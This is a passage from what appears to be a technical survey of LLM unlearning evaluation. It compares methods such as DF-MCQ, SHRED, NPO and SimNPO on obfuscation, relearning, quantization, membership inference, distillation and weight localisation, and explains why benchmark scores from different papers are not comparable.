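Some methods ranked differently on questions than on passages. SimNPO did better than NPO on questions but much worse on passages, where its output overlapped with the books more than before unlearning. NPO probably did well on passages because it trained on the text of the books. FLAT looked reasonable on questions, but it could barely continue any passage, so its low score for Harry Potter is weak evidence of unlearning.

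### Wrong answers and missing answers

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing a fact from hiding it among false ones, which it calls obfuscation. If a fact has been removed, the entropy of the model's possible answers should be about the same as if the model had trained without it. A model that has merely learned two false genres for Montenegro will tend to choose between those two, and may give the true one when a question rules them out.

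Their own method, DF-MCQ, makes the model equally uncertain about every option in a multiple-choice question. The model writes 20 passages about the person to be forgotten, and a language model turns each passage into questions, 300 to 400 per person. Nobody has to mark the correct options. If $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution over C options and U gives each option the same probability, the loss for one question is

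$$D_{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, U) = \log C - H(P_\theta)$$

where H is the entropy. For probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, the loss is about 0.72, and it reaches zero when all four are 0.25. Another loss keeps the model's original predictions on questions about 100 other celebrities. The method therefore needs only a name and some retain subjects, but the generated options can contain the very facts it should remove.

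Sun and colleagues made Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters forget two people at a time. They compared DF-MCQ with WHP+, a successor to Eldan and Russinovich's method that trains the model on passages about other people with the names swapped:

| Measure | Before | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true answers, open questions | 53.0 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Refusals, open questions | 0% | 9.2% | 92.7% |
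| Accuracy with five options (chance: 20%) | 74.3% | 36.7% | 18.9% |
| Entropy with five options (maximum: 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Accuracy on related facts to keep | 76.7% | 73.1% | 63.2% |

WHP+ seemed fairly successful on open questions, but when given options it still picked the true one almost twice as often as chance. For one pair of people, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 71.8%.

The yes-or-no questions are less informative. WHP+ agreed with every true statement about the forgotten people, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure, but it also agreed with every false one, so its answers don't show whether it still knows the facts. DF-MCQ agreed with 78% of the true statements, 58% of one set of false statements and 66% of another. That could mean some knowledge remains, but with only 23 true statements, the difference may be due to chance.

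DF-MCQ also has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same kind of question as the multiple-choice test. The refusals are better evidence that the effect extends to other formats, although Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused.

I doubt Sun and colleagues' assumption that refusals reliably show that knowledge has been removed. The model that Scholten and colleagues trained to refuse still had the answers. Chen and colleagues found something similar in models that take images as well as text. When the models had to choose an answer and could not refuse, a model whose internal activations were steered by one method still chose the forgotten target 45.83% of the time. Sun and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

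Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals can also reveal which questions were in a forget set. This matters when the question itself is sensitive, for example because it links a patient to a particular treatment.

### How quickly knowledge returns

Relearning tests briefly train an unlearned model on the material it was meant to forget and measure how much knowledge returns. Any model learns something from this training, so the baseline is a model retrained without that material.

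Hu and colleagues used 40 of the 400 TOFU questions about 20 forgotten authors. SHRED, which lowers the probability of a text's least predictable words, came closest to the retrained model:

| Model | Rise in average probability of the correct answers |
|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

SHRED's average was about 0.055 before the test. If the average covers all 400 questions, learning the 40 answers perfectly would have raised it by less than 0.10. The rest of the rise must have come from questions the model hadn't just seen, so some of the knowledge probably survived.

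The figures for NPO and RMU need some caution. Hu and colleagues write that both started near zero, but they list 0.294 for NPO and 0.823 for RMU in their main results. A probability of 0.823 can't rise by 0.67, so the relearning test must have used different versions of these models.

Other researchers have also found that models quickly relearn what older methods trained them to forget. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Llama 2 rapidly recovered TOFU answers after gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which recovery rates were above 88% for leading methods. There seem to be no published relearning tests of PMC or DUET.

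Slow relearning isn't always a good sign, though. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU's accuracy on the forgotten questions rose by 27 percentage points after relearning, but some models recovered little, either because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour or because it had barely changed them.

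Knowledge can return without any training on the forgotten material. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which can erase the small changes made by unlearning. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the paper's own method, which acts while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, performed best after such rounding, and UNDIAL came second. UNDIAL suppressed more of the memorised content but lost up to 0.06 in utility.

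Hu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could detect the forgotten texts (membership inference), using MUSE's PrivLeak score. The ideal is zero:

| Benchmark | Before | SHRED |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | −99.8 | −12.2 |
| MUSE, books | −57.5 | −37.9 |

SHRED removed most of the trace on news but only about a third of it on books. On news, training on one or two examples at a time brought the score close to zero after roughly 10,000 steps, while batches of 32 barely changed it in the same time.

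SHRED also handled repeated deletion requests fairly well. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the TOFU forget set from 2 authors to 10 and then to 20, utility fell by 0.08 over the three rounds with SHRED, compared with about 0.15 with NPO and RMU.

### Perfect outputs with the old weights

A model can match a retrained model's outputs almost exactly and still relearn the unlearned material much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token distributions until the KL divergence was close to zero.

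By the usual standard, this is perfect unlearning of Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened when they made a model forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

They also trained a student with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from what remained in the old weights. PMC, DUET and SHRED all start from the original model's weights, so even an ideal target distribution wouldn't guarantee that they remove the knowledge.

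Lee, Foote and colleagues' remedy is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a new model. To save computing time, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them completely:

$$\theta_{damaged} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model it replaces. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β at 1 the student starts as pure noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model, using the unlearned model as its teacher.

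At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computing time, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Removing one person's address from a large model this way would still take far too much computing time. The method makes more sense for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one and can unlearn dangerous knowledge beforehand.

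### Changing the right weights

Researchers usually don't know which weights hold a fact, so they can't check whether unlearning changed them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this by choosing the weights in advance. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. When training a model on one group's personal details, they updated only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each group. They used three groups as the people to forget and the other three as the people to keep.

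They then measured localisation precision, the probability that a weight holding forget-set details shows stronger signs of change after unlearning than a weight outside that set. Random changes would give 0.5 and perfect targeting 1. These are the results for email addresses in the model with 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Email tokens still predicted correctly | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|
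| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| Gradient method told where the details are | 1.6% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit and MemFlex try to find the relevant parts of the model before editing them, but they did no better than chance. SimNPO suppressed most of the answers, with a precision only slightly above chance. Another method had high precision, as expected, because Boglioni and colleagues let it edit only the right weights.

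After unlearning, the models were trained on other people's details and then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the method that used the known location of the information in the weights leaked the fewest. This suggests that changing the right weights makes forgetting last longer.

But the link isn't consistent. For phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the method with the known location did. Some of that resistance may come from damage to the model. SimNPO lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with at most 3 points in the smaller model.

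Boglioni and colleagues didn't test PMC, DUET or SHRED. None of them directs its updates to the weights where a fact is stored, so their precision is probably low, but this is a guess. Ordinary models may also spread a fact over far more weights than these specially trained ones do, in which case there may be no small set of weights to target.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

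DUET's 7.27 after a counter-instruction and SHRED's rise of 0.15 after relearning measure different things on different models. Even when papers use the same benchmark, their results for the same method can be far apart. These are three sets of RWKU scores for forgotten people, where lower is better:

| Experiments | Before unlearning | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unilogit | 68.4 | 19.3 |
| RULE | 76.9 | 40.3 |
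| SHRED | 80.1 | 50.6 |

NPO's scores differ by 31 points, which is more than the gap between many competing methods within a single paper. Part of the reason is that NPO was given retain data in the SHRED experiments but not in the Unilogit experiments. Tuning also differs. Scholten and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for every method, but few papers tune older methods that thoroughly.

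TOFU forget sets also vary, covering 2, 10 or 20 authors, and methods that work well on 2 can fail on 20. In relearning tests, Hu and colleagues retrained on a tenth of the forget set and measured probabilities, while *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* used the whole set and measured overlap in wording. Retraining on the whole set mostly shows how fast a model learns answers it is seeing again, while retraining on a tenth also shows whether a few answers bring back others.

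A fair comparison would use the same model, forget set, tuning budget and relearning schedule for every method. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) does part of this for models that take images. It gives the same examples, for the same number of steps, to the unlearned model and to a model trained only on retain data.
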